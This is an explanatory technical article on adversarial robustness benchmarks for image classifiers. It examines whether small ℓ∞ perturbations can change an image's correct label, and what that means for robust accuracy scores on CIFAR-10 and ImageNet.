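# Can small adversarial perturbations change an image's correct label? Human judgments and the meaning of robust accuracy

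## How robust accuracy is scored, and what it assumes about labels

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values, chosen by an algorithm to make an image classifier give a different answer. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs have almost no resistance to such changes. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this research, lists a standard model that labels 94.78% of unperturbed test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Robust models, which are trained to withstand these perturbations, do much better. Researchers compare them by robust accuracy, which is the share of test images for which an attack finds no perturbation, within a fixed limit, that makes the model give a wrong label.

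Robust accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches the dataset's label for the unperturbed image. Nobody checks whether that label still fits the perturbed image. This is harmless as long as no perturbation within the size limit changes what the image shows, which researchers have usually assumed. Human studies have since cast doubt on that assumption for at least some images and limits. Some researchers hold that the original label remains correct anyway. Others think that some of the best robust models' remaining errors come from images that no longer show their original class, and still others argue that no limit on perturbation size can guarantee that the label stays correct.

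### One image and its budget

CIFAR-10, the dataset with the most entries on RobustBench, has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and a test set of 10,000 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. A model receives an image as 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels, and returns one of the ten class names. If the model returns "horse" for a photograph of a horse, the attacker may add a perturbation to the image, and succeeds if the model then returns any other class.

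The budget, ε, is the maximum size of that perturbation. On the usual CIFAR-10 test it is 8/255. Colour values in the original file are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once and choose the direction separately for each. If every value moved up by eight, a person would see a slightly brighter horse. The effect of 3,072 coordinated shifts on a picture this coarse is much less obvious.

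Measuring the size of a perturbation takes a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single number. Imagine an image of three grey pixels, and a perturbation that raises one by 8, lowers another by 3 and leaves the last alone:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so here it is 8.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of 64 + 9, or about 8.5.
- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, so here it is 2.

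If one pixel instead changes by 100 and the other two stay the same, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms both rise to 100, but the ℓ0 norm falls to 1. Which of the two perturbations is smaller therefore depends on the norm, and none of the three calculations uses any information about what the pixels depict.

The 8/255 budget is an ℓ∞ limit. RobustBench also keeps a CIFAR-10 ranking under the ℓ2 norm, with a budget of 0.5 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the two rankings permit quite different amounts of change. RobustBench's stated reason for using these norms is that they are the most studied in the literature. That is a sensible reason for a leaderboard meant to compare results, but it has no bearing on what people see.

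### From the formula to an attack

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the robust error of a model f as follows (in slightly different notation, where the bold 1 makes their shorthand explicit):

$$\mathrm{RE}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\Delta\,:\,\|\Delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\Delta)\neq y\big]$$

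x is an image, y its original label and Δ a perturbation. The bold 1 with its condition equals 1 when the model's answer differs from y and 0 when it matches. The maximum is taken over every perturbation within the budget, so it equals 1 if any of them makes the model's answer differ from y. The model is scored correct on the horse image only if it answers "horse" for every perturbation within the budget. The outer symbol denotes the average over images drawn from the data distribution, and robust accuracy is one minus that average.

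A perturbation of zero is also within the budget, so an image the model gets wrong before any attack counts as a robust error too. The formula keeps y the same for every Δ and has no term for the possibility that x + Δ shows something other than y.

Nobody can evaluate the maximum by brute force. Each of a small image's 3,072 values has 17 possible whole-number settings, so the number of candidate perturbations has nearly 3,800 digits. In practice, researchers run one particular attack on each test image and count how often the model still gives the original label. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) define this measure as accuracy against an attack in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. An attack can miss a perturbation that would change the model's answer, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the images tested.

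The standard search method is projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give its update rule, where S is the set of perturbations within 8/255, α the step size, θ the model's weights and L the loss:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta^{t-1}}L(f_{\theta}(x^{t-1}),y)\right)\right)$$

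The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the budget. It uses the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to "horse", because the right-or-wrong score is flat almost everywhere and so gives no direction to move in. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 values would increase the loss, and the attack moves every value one step in that direction. The projection then returns any value more than 8/255 from the original to that limit, and the cycle repeats. These steps aim to lower the model's probability for "horse", and the calculation does not include whether a person would still see a horse.

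Adversarial training runs the same search during training. At each iteration, the attack perturbs the training images against the current model, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps of 2/255, so each iteration took about nine times as much computation as a normal one, and they trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. Both the training and the test therefore assume that the perturbations leave the correct label unchanged. If a perturbation within the budget did turn the horse into what people would call a deer, adversarial training would still train the model to answer "horse".

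A single attack with badly chosen settings can make a weak model look strong. To prevent this, RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The set includes modified versions of projected gradient descent, which use the model's gradients, and a black-box search, which only queries the model's outputs. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail. The ranking is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a failure. Labeling a horse "deer" and labeling it "truck" therefore lower the score equally, although a person might find "deer" quite reasonable and "truck" absurd.

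Certification proves mathematically, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget will make the model mislabel the image, whereas an attack searches for one that will. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a certified CIFAR-10 model with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But the same model labels only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

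A proof of this kind covers only the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that has a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. This means that for 87% of test digits, the model is certain to give the original label to every image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.4 of the range, or 102 of 255 grey levels. Within that limit, they produced images that people read as a different digit. The certificate still guarantees that the model will give those images the original label.

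### The leading scores in 2026

For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy on unperturbed images, the AutoAttack accuracy and a "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if a stronger attack has found more errors. It also lists the architecture, any extra training data and whether the AutoAttack result looks unreliable. It ranks models by their best known robust accuracy.

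In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was still the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%, apparently because new entries have largely stopped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which compares 186 robust models with their standard counterparts, dates the newest model on RobustBench to 2024. It ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it has a different leader, a version of the same Bartoldson model with an extra operator called MeanSparse, at 75.28%. RobustBench lowers that score to 73.10% because of an attack that substitutes an approximate gradient where the true one is not useful.

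Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a higher accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, an architecture that had previously done poorly on small datasets. RobustBench had not listed the result by April 2026. It is self-reported, and the paper compares it with an older record of 71.07%. The model is a plain transformer with conventional adversarial training, so there is less reason to expect a correction like the one made to MeanSparse's score.

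On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The top entry in Bunzel's tables is again a MeanSparse model, built on a transformer called Swin-L, with 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure may be slightly too high, because two MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10 lost two to three points under the stronger attack. It is also probably not the best published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims an improvement of 11.4 points over the earlier ℓ∞ record on ImageNet.

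| Model | Test | Unperturbed accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarially trained model (2018) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse version of the same model (2024) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
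| Wu and colleagues (2025) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | not on the board |
| MeanSparse Swin-L (2024) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | not in Bunzel's tables |

The residual robust error, the share of images that the best robust models still get wrong under attack, is therefore about 26% on CIFAR-10. The leading model mislabels 6.3% of the images even without a perturbation, though most of these images can be classified correctly, since the best standard models reach 99.5% accuracy. The remaining 20 points come from images that the model labels correctly until the attack. On ImageNet, 21.2 points of the error come from unperturbed images and 16.7 from the perturbations. Any argument that a perturbation changed the correct label must mainly concern the 20 points on CIFAR-10 and the 16.7 on ImageNet.

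### Where the score and human judgment part

The distance limit is a substitute for a labelling oracle, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as an ideal judge that gives every possible image its true class, or puts it in a "garbage class" if it has none. With an oracle, an adversarial example could be defined as any image that an attacker has constructed so that the model's answer differs from the oracle's. Without one, researchers restrict the attacker to small changes and assume that these don't change the oracle's label. Dong and colleagues explain that the attacker may make only small changes because adversarial images are supposed to look the same as the originals to human eyes.

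In experiments, a group of people stands in for the oracle, though it is disputed whether their judgments should determine the correct label. Using people for the leaderboard would take a lot of work because the attacks produce a new set of perturbed images for each model. With 98 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10,000 test images per model, people would have to judge nearly a million images.

Suppose that people did label them. Start from an image that both the model and the people called "horse" before the attack. Either party may then keep its answer or change it:

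| | People keep the original label | People change their label |
|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its answer** | Benchmark: right. By the human label: right. | Benchmark: right. By the human label: wrong. This is an invariance error. |
| **Model changes its answer** | Benchmark: wrong. By the human label: wrong. This is a sensitivity error. | Benchmark: wrong. By the human label: right if the model's new label is the one people give, otherwise wrong. |

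A model makes a sensitivity error, the familiar kind, when it changes its prediction even though people would give the image the same label as before. It makes an invariance error when it keeps its prediction even though people would now label the image differently. Scoring against the benchmark's label gives the same result as scoring against the human label as long as people keep the original label, which they always would if the assumption behind the perturbation budget were true.

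Suppose the perturbed horse now looks like a deer to most people. The benchmark still scores "horse" as correct and "deer" as wrong, even though "deer" matches what most people see. "Truck" is wrong by either standard. If people no longer see any clear class, no answer is right, and it would probably be fairest to drop the image. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such images from their definition of invariance errors.

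Robust accuracy overstates a model's agreement with people when the model makes invariance errors, and understates it when the model and people change their answers in the same way. A leaderboard figure doesn't show how often either happens.

The two kinds of error also differ greatly in how easy they are to find. The attack searches only for perturbations that change the model's answer. When it succeeds, it produces an image that researchers can show to people, as Bartoldson and colleagues did on a small scale. When it fails, the model is scored as correct and the search ends, so an invariance error, in which the correct label changes but the model's answer does not, is counted as a failed attack. Finding invariance errors requires searching for perturbations that change what people see, and no one can compute a gradient through a human observer. Tramèr and colleagues had to build candidates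 from images of other classes, taking minutes of computation per candidate, and then ask people about every one. They counted a label as changed when more than 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

Even the easier check is limited, because the formula takes a maximum over all perturbations in the budget. Suppose an attack changes the model's prediction from "horse" to "deer", and people agree that the perturbed image shows a deer. The model has arguably made no mistake on that image. But the budget contains an enormous number of other perturbations of the same horse, and the model may well fail on one that still clearly shows a horse. The attack does not select for such perturbations, so the image it returns is not enough to determine whether the model deserves credit for the horse.

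## The view that the original label stands

The simplest way to read a robust accuracy score is that every failure is the model's mistake. If each colour value in a picture of a horse changes by at most 8 out of 255, the picture still shows a horse, so a model that now answers "deer" is wrong. On this reading, the best CIFAR-10 models still have to learn to classify the 26% of test images they get wrong under such perturbations. One could also defend the label by saying that the camera photographed a horse, but the main argument is that the picture still looks like one.

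Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) hold a version of this view in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They write that networks are still far less robust than human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. At a perturbation size of 8/255, they count an attack as successful whenever the network's prediction differs from the original class.

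*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adds that human vision proves that high robust accuracy is possible, since people are accurate enough to supply the datasets' labels and small perturbations don't affect them. It also uses a family of artificial problems to show why models might still fall short. In these problems, one input value reveals the class, so a simple linear model makes no errors on ordinary data. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists, but the relation between the other input values and the class is hard to learn. Models could therefore keep failing for a long time on images whose labels are correct. The weak point is the premise that small perturbations don't affect human vision, which is disputed for shifts of 8/255 on a picture 32 pixels wide.

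### Where 8/255 came from

The first argument for a perturbation budget was based on the limited precision of digital images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that these images often store each value in 8 bits and discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A perturbation below that precision should not change a classifier's output, at least in problems with well-separated classes. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't justify a budget of 8/255, which is eight times larger.

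The experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used perturbations much larger than the sensor argument can justify. On MNIST the budget was 0.25, a quarter of the full range. The paper's reasons were that the pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people can read the perturbed digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.1, but it applied to preprocessed images with a different scale, so it isn't the source of 8/255. The paper also describes adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that copies labels from nearby points.

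*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established adversarial training with projected gradient descent, uses the CIFAR-10 figure. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They adopted the ℓ∞ limit as a natural notion of similarity from recent research, but called for more comprehensive notions. The number 8 is just one of their experimental settings. They recognised that a budget can be too large. They criticised an earlier result at 0.7 of the range because any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image uniformly grey, and they noted that some of their own larger ℓ2 perturbations of MNIST digits could confuse even a person.

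Budgets varied for some time after that. Dong and colleagues (2019) tested defences that included two CIFAR-10 models with target budgets of 8/255, another with 2/255, and three ImageNet models with 16/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then fixed 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*. They took these thresholds from the literature and wrote that researchers had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same". But the fourfold difference between the ImageNet budgets of 16/255 and 4/255 suggests that researchers did not choose them based only on what people can see.

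The choice of 8/255 seems to rest on convention and on researchers looking at the pictures, which doesn't make it wrong. The view that the original label stands also doesn't require the perturbation to be invisible. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for an early collection of attack software, already warned that a larger ε makes a perturbation easier for a person to detect, but a person can notice speckles on a horse and still recognize the horse.

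### The distance between classes

If some horses in CIFAR-10 were almost identical to some deer, a small perturbation could turn one into the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. The smallest distances were:

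| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images, including three photographs in Restricted ImageNet that each appear twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog". In CIFAR-10, the closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, or about 54 of 255 levels. The perturbation budget is 8 levels, so even perturbing both images towards each other by the full budget would close only 16 of those 54 levels.

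Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least twice the budget apart. It picks the class with the nearest member:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_{i}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images in class i. Suppose the CIFAR-10 distances hold for all such images. A horse image is then at distance 0 from the horse class and at least 54 levels from every other class. After any perturbation within the 8-level budget, it is at most 8 levels from the horse class and at least 46 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "horse". Yang and colleagues measured only a sample of each class and acknowledge that closer pairs may exist, but they expect such pairs to be too rare to matter on the test sets.

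They also showed that an ordinary neural network can represent such a classifier. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the test images reached 99.99% accuracy under attack. When the test images were left out of training, adversarial training produced about 93% on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. They concluded that the main problem is poor generalisation, meaning that what a model learns from the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. Their results with dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, supported this. Dropout raised the test accuracy under attack of their best CIFAR-10 model from 48.6% to 52.3%, and cut the gap to its training accuracy from 42.7 points to 26.5.

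The measurements are good evidence that the scoring rule is consistent, since no CIFAR-10 image in them is close enough to both a horse and a deer for the benchmark to require both answers. But they don't establish that "horse" is the right answer for every perturbation of a horse image within the budget. The theorem defines success as giving the original label to every perturbed image, so it can't also be evidence that the label fits. High training accuracy isn't evidence of this either, because a network can memorise the original label whether or not it still fits the perturbed image.

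The distances are also a poor measure of how different two images look. An attacker who wants a horse to look like a deer can make any picture that people see as a deer, but the measurements cover only photographs already in the dataset. And the ℓ∞ distance between two photographs may come from a single background pixel.

To show that real classes are better separated than random ones, Yang and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between images with different labels fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets, so the closest pairs are indeed better separated under the real labels. But both distances are still more than twice the budget, so the theorem implies that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the meaningless labels too. The average distance from a training image to its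 nearest neighbour with another label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476, so separation on this scale mostly reflects how far apart any two photographs are.

MNIST comes close to a direct counterexample. At a budget of 0.4, the theorem requires classes to be 0.8 apart. Every test digit is at least 0.812 from every training digit of another class. The closest training digits of different classes are only 0.737 apart, but the average distance from a training digit to the nearest one of another class is 0.99. Tramèr and colleagues still produced images within this budget that people read as a different digit.

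### Progress at a fixed budget

If residual robust error consisted of images whose labels had changed, one might expect it to stay where it was. It has fallen by about half since 2017:

| Date | Source of the CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, 20-step projected gradient descent | 45.8% |
| 2019 | Best model tested by Dong and colleagues, strongest attack | 55.8% |
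| October 2020 | RobustBench entry in Croce and colleagues | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Top RobustBench entry in Croce and colleagues | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Two successive records cited by Bartoldson and colleagues | 70.69%, then 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |

The later models generally faced stronger attacks, so the table probably understates the improvement. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 87.3% for the 2017 model to 93.68% for the 2024 one, even though some researchers had argued that robustness inevitably reduces it. Bunzel finds that the most recent robust models are closer to standard models in ordinary accuracy than the early ones were, though the gap is still substantial. Much of this progress required no fundamentally new idea. According to Croce and colleagues, the best entries on their leaderboard were still variants of adversarial training with additions such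 as extra data and weight averaging.

Even researchers who doubt the labels expect further gains in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs that it would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. By that estimate, more than half of the present 26% error could in principle be eliminated, although they consider the computation required impractical.

This argument is flawed because the attack creates new perturbations for each model. The 2024 model was never tested on the images that the 2017 model misclassified, so the table can't show that it classifies those images correctly. A model can also reduce any error on this benchmark by learning to keep the original label, even when an image of a horse now looks like a deer. Falling error therefore shows that models keep the original label more often, but not that the label is still correct every time.

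A more informative test is to give one model the images that an attack made for another. If a perturbation turned a horse into a deer, a second competent model should often answer "deer" as well. Mądry and colleagues ran a similar test with two independently trained copies of the same network. Attacking the network directly lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%, but images made for the copy lowered it only to 64.2%. Dong and colleagues found a larger gap between direct and transferred attacks when the models had different training methods. The accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model fell from 84.9% to 56.8% under a direct attack, but only to 72.2% on images made for another robust model.

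This is better evidence for the view than the falling error, because much of the damage depended on the particular model under attack, as one would expect from flaws in that model. The rest of the damage is harder to interpret. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial images transfer strongly between robust models but poorly from robust models to standard ones. Robust models may share a flaw, or they may be responding to a real change in the picture that standard models do not detect.

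Both transfer experiments also used models that made far more errors than today's. The remaining errors may differ from those that training has since removed, especially since Bartoldson and colleagues note from earlier work that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more easily than attacks on standard networks do.

### A rule without a judge

Someone could accept all these objections and still want to keep the original label as the scoring rule, because it makes models easy to compare. Anyone can run AutoAttack without recruiting people to look at images. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports that it needs about as much computation as the evaluations researchers were already doing.

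Researchers had good reason to want a rule that leaves little room to dispute labels. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and to 7.4% under a simple follow-up attack. Without such a rule, a defence's inventors could dismiss any successful attack by claiming that it had changed the image's correct label, and refuting each claim would take a new human study.

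A fixed rule still doesn't produce a single ranking of robustness. Dong and colleagues compared two adversarially trained models and found that one was more accurate than the other at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. They advised researchers to plot accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting one point. RobustBench ranks models at 8/255, and a different convention might have given a different order.

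Even if some of the original labels are wrong for the perturbed images, the ranking has a clear meaning, because it orders models by how often they keep the original label against a standard attack. That is useful to know, although keeping the original label isn't quite the same as being right. Croce and colleagues found, for example, that models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on photographs from other sources, although these models often had higher ordinary accuracy too.

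Treating a ranking by robust accuracy as a ranking of correctness assumes that wrong labels lower every model's score by about the same amount. The attack makes different images for each model, so this isn't guaranteed. Large differences should remain anyway. Erasing the 28-point gap between the 2017 and 2024 models would require a very large number of wrong labels, nearly all counting against the older model. But only 0.6 points separate the 2024 leader from its MeanSparse version. If wrong labels affected 1% of the test images for one and none for the other, the order could reverse.

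## The view that part of the remaining error is label change

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to count the label changes among the errors of the 2024 leader, which was their own model. AutoAttack had made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people looked at all of these, and by the researchers' count 727 no longer fit their original label. The other 1,902 still did, so even on this account label change doesn't explain most of the model's errors. The researchers claim that an 8/255 budget lets the attack produce some images that people can't label correctly either, except by luck, so a perfect score is impossible for anyone.

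### Three people and GPT-4

The raters were three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could read images. The people labeled images on a web page in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image, they chose one of ten class names and marked their confidence as low or high. The page had no "none of these" option, so someone who couldn't recognize the image still had to choose a class and could only show their doubt by marking low confidence. GPT-4 got much the same instructions in a written prompt.

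The three people also labelled the original images. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. This comparison matters because the images were hard even unperturbed. The network had misclassified about 630 of the originals, and judging by their accuracy, the people mislabelled more than a tenth of them too.

GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 (44.12%) of the perturbed images. It didn't label the originals, so it is hard to tell how many of its errors came from the perturbations and how many from the images being only 32 pixels wide.

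Using one's own research group as raters is an obvious weakness, though it could bias the results in either direction. A rater who hopes to find label changes may be quick to see a dog in a perturbed horse. But the raters also knew that the pictures had been attacked, which may have led them to discount the dog-like features and answer "horse". The web page also showed running totals of how often a rater's answers matched the dataset's label and how often they matched the network's. A rater who watched these totals could gradually learn what the attack tends to do. Bartoldson and colleagues list only the small number of raters as a limitation.

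### Which images count as invalid

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. They trusted confident answers because these were usually correct. An image whose only correct answer came from an unsure person or from GPT-4 counted as invalid, because a rater will sometimes guess the original label when there are only ten classes to choose from.

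This can favor the original label even when most of the people choose a different one. If two of the three people confidently call a perturbed horse a dog and the third confidently calls it a horse, the image still counts as valid, and the network's answer of "dog" counts as an error.

The rule can also wrongly attribute an invalid image to the attack, because it ignores what people said about the unperturbed version. An image counts as invalid even if nobody could recognise the original photograph, so the 727 invalid images may include some that were unrecognisable before they were perturbed.

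Bartoldson and colleagues call an invalid image deceptive if most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. About 280 images, or 39% of the invalid ones, are deceptive, and the network was right about them if judged by the human label. The printed examples include a cat and a deer that look like birds after the attack, a bird that looks like a deer, and a horse and another deer that look like dogs. The researchers say the perturbed images have features of birds, deer or dogs that are clearly absent from the originals.

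The remaining invalid images are ambiguous, showing no clear object. People described the objects in them as warped or impossible to make out, but found the unperturbed versions easier to classify. After the study, one person commented that the attack could blur part of an object into the background.

The paper also shows the effect of two attacks on one image of a horse. After AutoAttack, people no longer agreed that it was a horse. After the weaker ten-step attack that the researchers used in training, it looked to people like a dog, a horse or something in between. Some labels used in adversarial training may therefore be wrong too, but we can't tell how many from a single image.

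### The corrected score

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves a test set of 9,273. The network's 7,371 correct answers stay the same, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on both versions of the test:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| The network's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |

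The 90.46% is an estimate, because nobody labelled the 7,371 perturbed images that the network classified correctly. It assumes that people would get all of those right, and adds the roughly 1,675 images that the average person labelled correctly among the other 2,629. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound and point out that it doesn't represent how people would perform if an attacker could target them directly, as AutoAttack targeted the network. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 85.31%.

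They sometimes write that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the perturbed images. Their own count of invalid images is lower, at 7.3% of the test set. The 10% figure matches the average person's error rate, which includes ordinary mistakes. The average person still made mistakes on images that the rule accepts as valid, which is why the last figure in the table is 96.46% and not 100%.

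The removal is also one-sided because it excludes only images the network got wrong. Any invariance errors among the 7,371 successes still count as correct.

### A loss that levels off

Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, so they looked at the images to see whether the problem was with the forecast or the benchmark.

The forecast is a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from the resources that go into it. To fit one, they adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common type of image classifier, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The training sets held 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of varying quality. Their main formula for the loss on perturbed test images is:

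$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. Increasing either one shrinks the term that contains it. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. B′ and E′ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

For the generator with the best images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B′ ≈ 7.5, E′ ≈ 0.56, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The largest of the eight networks, trained on 100 million of these images, should have a loss of about 0.06 + 0.11 + 0.56 = 0.73, and the floor, E′, makes up more than three quarters of it.

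To turn a loss into an accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of their training runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\times L$$

A loss of 0.73 converts to an accuracy of about 71%, in line with the records of 2023. If the synthetic images matched real ones perfectly, the loss floor would drop to 0.48, and the best possible accuracy would be 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898, or 89.8%. The 90% ceiling comes from this figure. Another formula in the paper, which also accounts for low-quality images causing overfitting sooner, has a floor of 0.52, which converts to 86.8%. Both accuracies are for an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give results about one point higher.

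Even approaching the ceiling would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match their figure for human performance. That training would take 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 roughly 3,000 years.

They see some significance in how close 89.8% is to the 90.46% they estimated for people. They think the error floor exists because some perturbed images no longer fit their labels, and both people and networks fail on those.

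### Whether the floor comes from changed labels

A fitted floor is the part of the loss that more parameters and more data of the same kind would not remove. Changed labels are one possible cause, but the fit doesn't distinguish them from other causes. Whether there is a floor at all also depends on the formula chosen for the fit.

The paper's simplest method shows this. It fits a power law with no floor term to the lowest losses reached at each level of computation. The table below compares this fit with the two formulas that have a floor, for one generator whose images are nearly as good as the best. The accuracies come from the straight line above.

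| Method | Loss at 10²⁵ operations | Accuracy | Floor | Accuracy at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88.3% | none | no ceiling |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 80.0% | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Formula with overfitting | 0.63 | 78.5% | 0.55 | 84.5% |

At 10²⁵ operations, the power law predicts a lower loss than the other two formulas predict at any scale. The record model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so these predictions are far from being tested. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three methods as broadly in agreement, which is true for choosing the size of the next network. But the methods differ on whether there is a ceiling, which is what matters here.

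Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The straight line fits the training runs very well, but it reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and an impossible 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. The record accuracy of 73.71% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69 on this line, so a floor of 0.48 is well below the loss of any model the researchers had trained.

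A classifier can also have a positive loss without making any mistakes, because the loss depends on how much probability it gives to the right class. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class from 100% to about 91% and gives each of the nine other classes about 1%. If the reported test loss includes this smoothing, a network that matched the targets exactly would have a loss of about 0.50, almost the same as the fitted floors. In that case the straight line would have to bend sharply, and we could learn nothing about labels from the floor.

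The floor may also be specific to the type of network and how it was trained, since all of the runs used WideResNets and nearly the same training recipe. The researchers want to see the law tested on other architectures and datasets. Wu and colleagues have since reported a slightly higher score with a transformer, but one result doesn't show where the floor for transformers would be.

Changed labels do not necessarily impose a minimum error rate, because a network could in principle keep answering "horse" for a horse that now looks like a dog. The nearest-image classifier that Yang and colleagues described would do this. Bartoldson and colleagues write that people and networks must "by definition" fail on invalid images, except by chance, but this is true of people and not necessarily of networks. Label change makes a perfect score strictly impossible only if the attack can turn an image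 of a horse and an image of a dog into the same image. Still, a practical network may be unable to learn such behaviour without also calling some real dogs horses, in which case changed labels would limit its accuracy.

The two 90% figures measure different things, so their agreement is less significant than it looks. One is the limit for a hypothetical network, and the other is the average score of three people, including their ordinary mistakes, on images that AutoAttack made for a particular real network. An attack on the hypothetical network would produce different images, perhaps with more or fewer label changes. If the 727 invalid images were the only obstacle to a perfect score, the limit should be near 92.7%, not 89.8% or 86.8%.

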